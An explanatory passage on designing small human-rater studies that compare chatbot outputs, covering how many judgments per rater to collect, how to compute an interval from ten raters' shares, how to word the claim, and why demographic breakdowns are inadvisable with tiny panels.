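A team that thinks it can afford only ten raters should first check whether it could hire more people for less time each. Ten people working two hours each supply 20 hours of judgments, as do 600 people working two minutes each, and at $12 an hour either panel costs $240 in pay. The larger panel adds platform fees, and each person has to read the instructions, but it may still be affordable for a simple comparison of short texts. It is not an option when the task needs specialists or long training.

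If a team can recruit only ten people, one judgment from each is nearly useless, because at least nine would have to agree for a significant result. The team should ask each person to judge many prompts, then analyse the ten individual shares of judgments favouring system B. Suppose each person judges 50 different prompts, their long-run shares vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, and together they prefer B in 60% of the 500 judgments. The 95% interval is then about 51% to 69%. Ten people can therefore reveal a strong preference, like the one for InstructGPT over GPT-3, but they can't show which of two closely matched chatbots people prefer.

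The team has to name the people its claim describes. If the ten raters are support staff at the company, the team might write: "Ten of our support staff preferred B in 60% of 500 judgments (95% interval 51% to 69%). We did not compare groups of raters, and customers may have different preferences." The interval describes what other support staff would prefer, provided the ten are a fair sample of them.

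The team should not publish a breakdown by gender, age or nationality. With five women and five men, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. With one or two people per nationality, it could not tell a national preference from a personal one, whatever analysis it used. Small groups would also make individual answers easy to identify. A sentence on how the team recruited the panel, with broad totals for any traits that matter, is enough.

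Choosing ten people who differ from one another is still worthwhile. A retired teacher and a young programmer may notice different faults in the same reply, and their comments can improve the prompts and instructions for a larger study. If the team needs to know whether preferences vary by age, it can look for a public dataset with a large panel and similar texts, or save its budget until it can recruit enough people in each age group.
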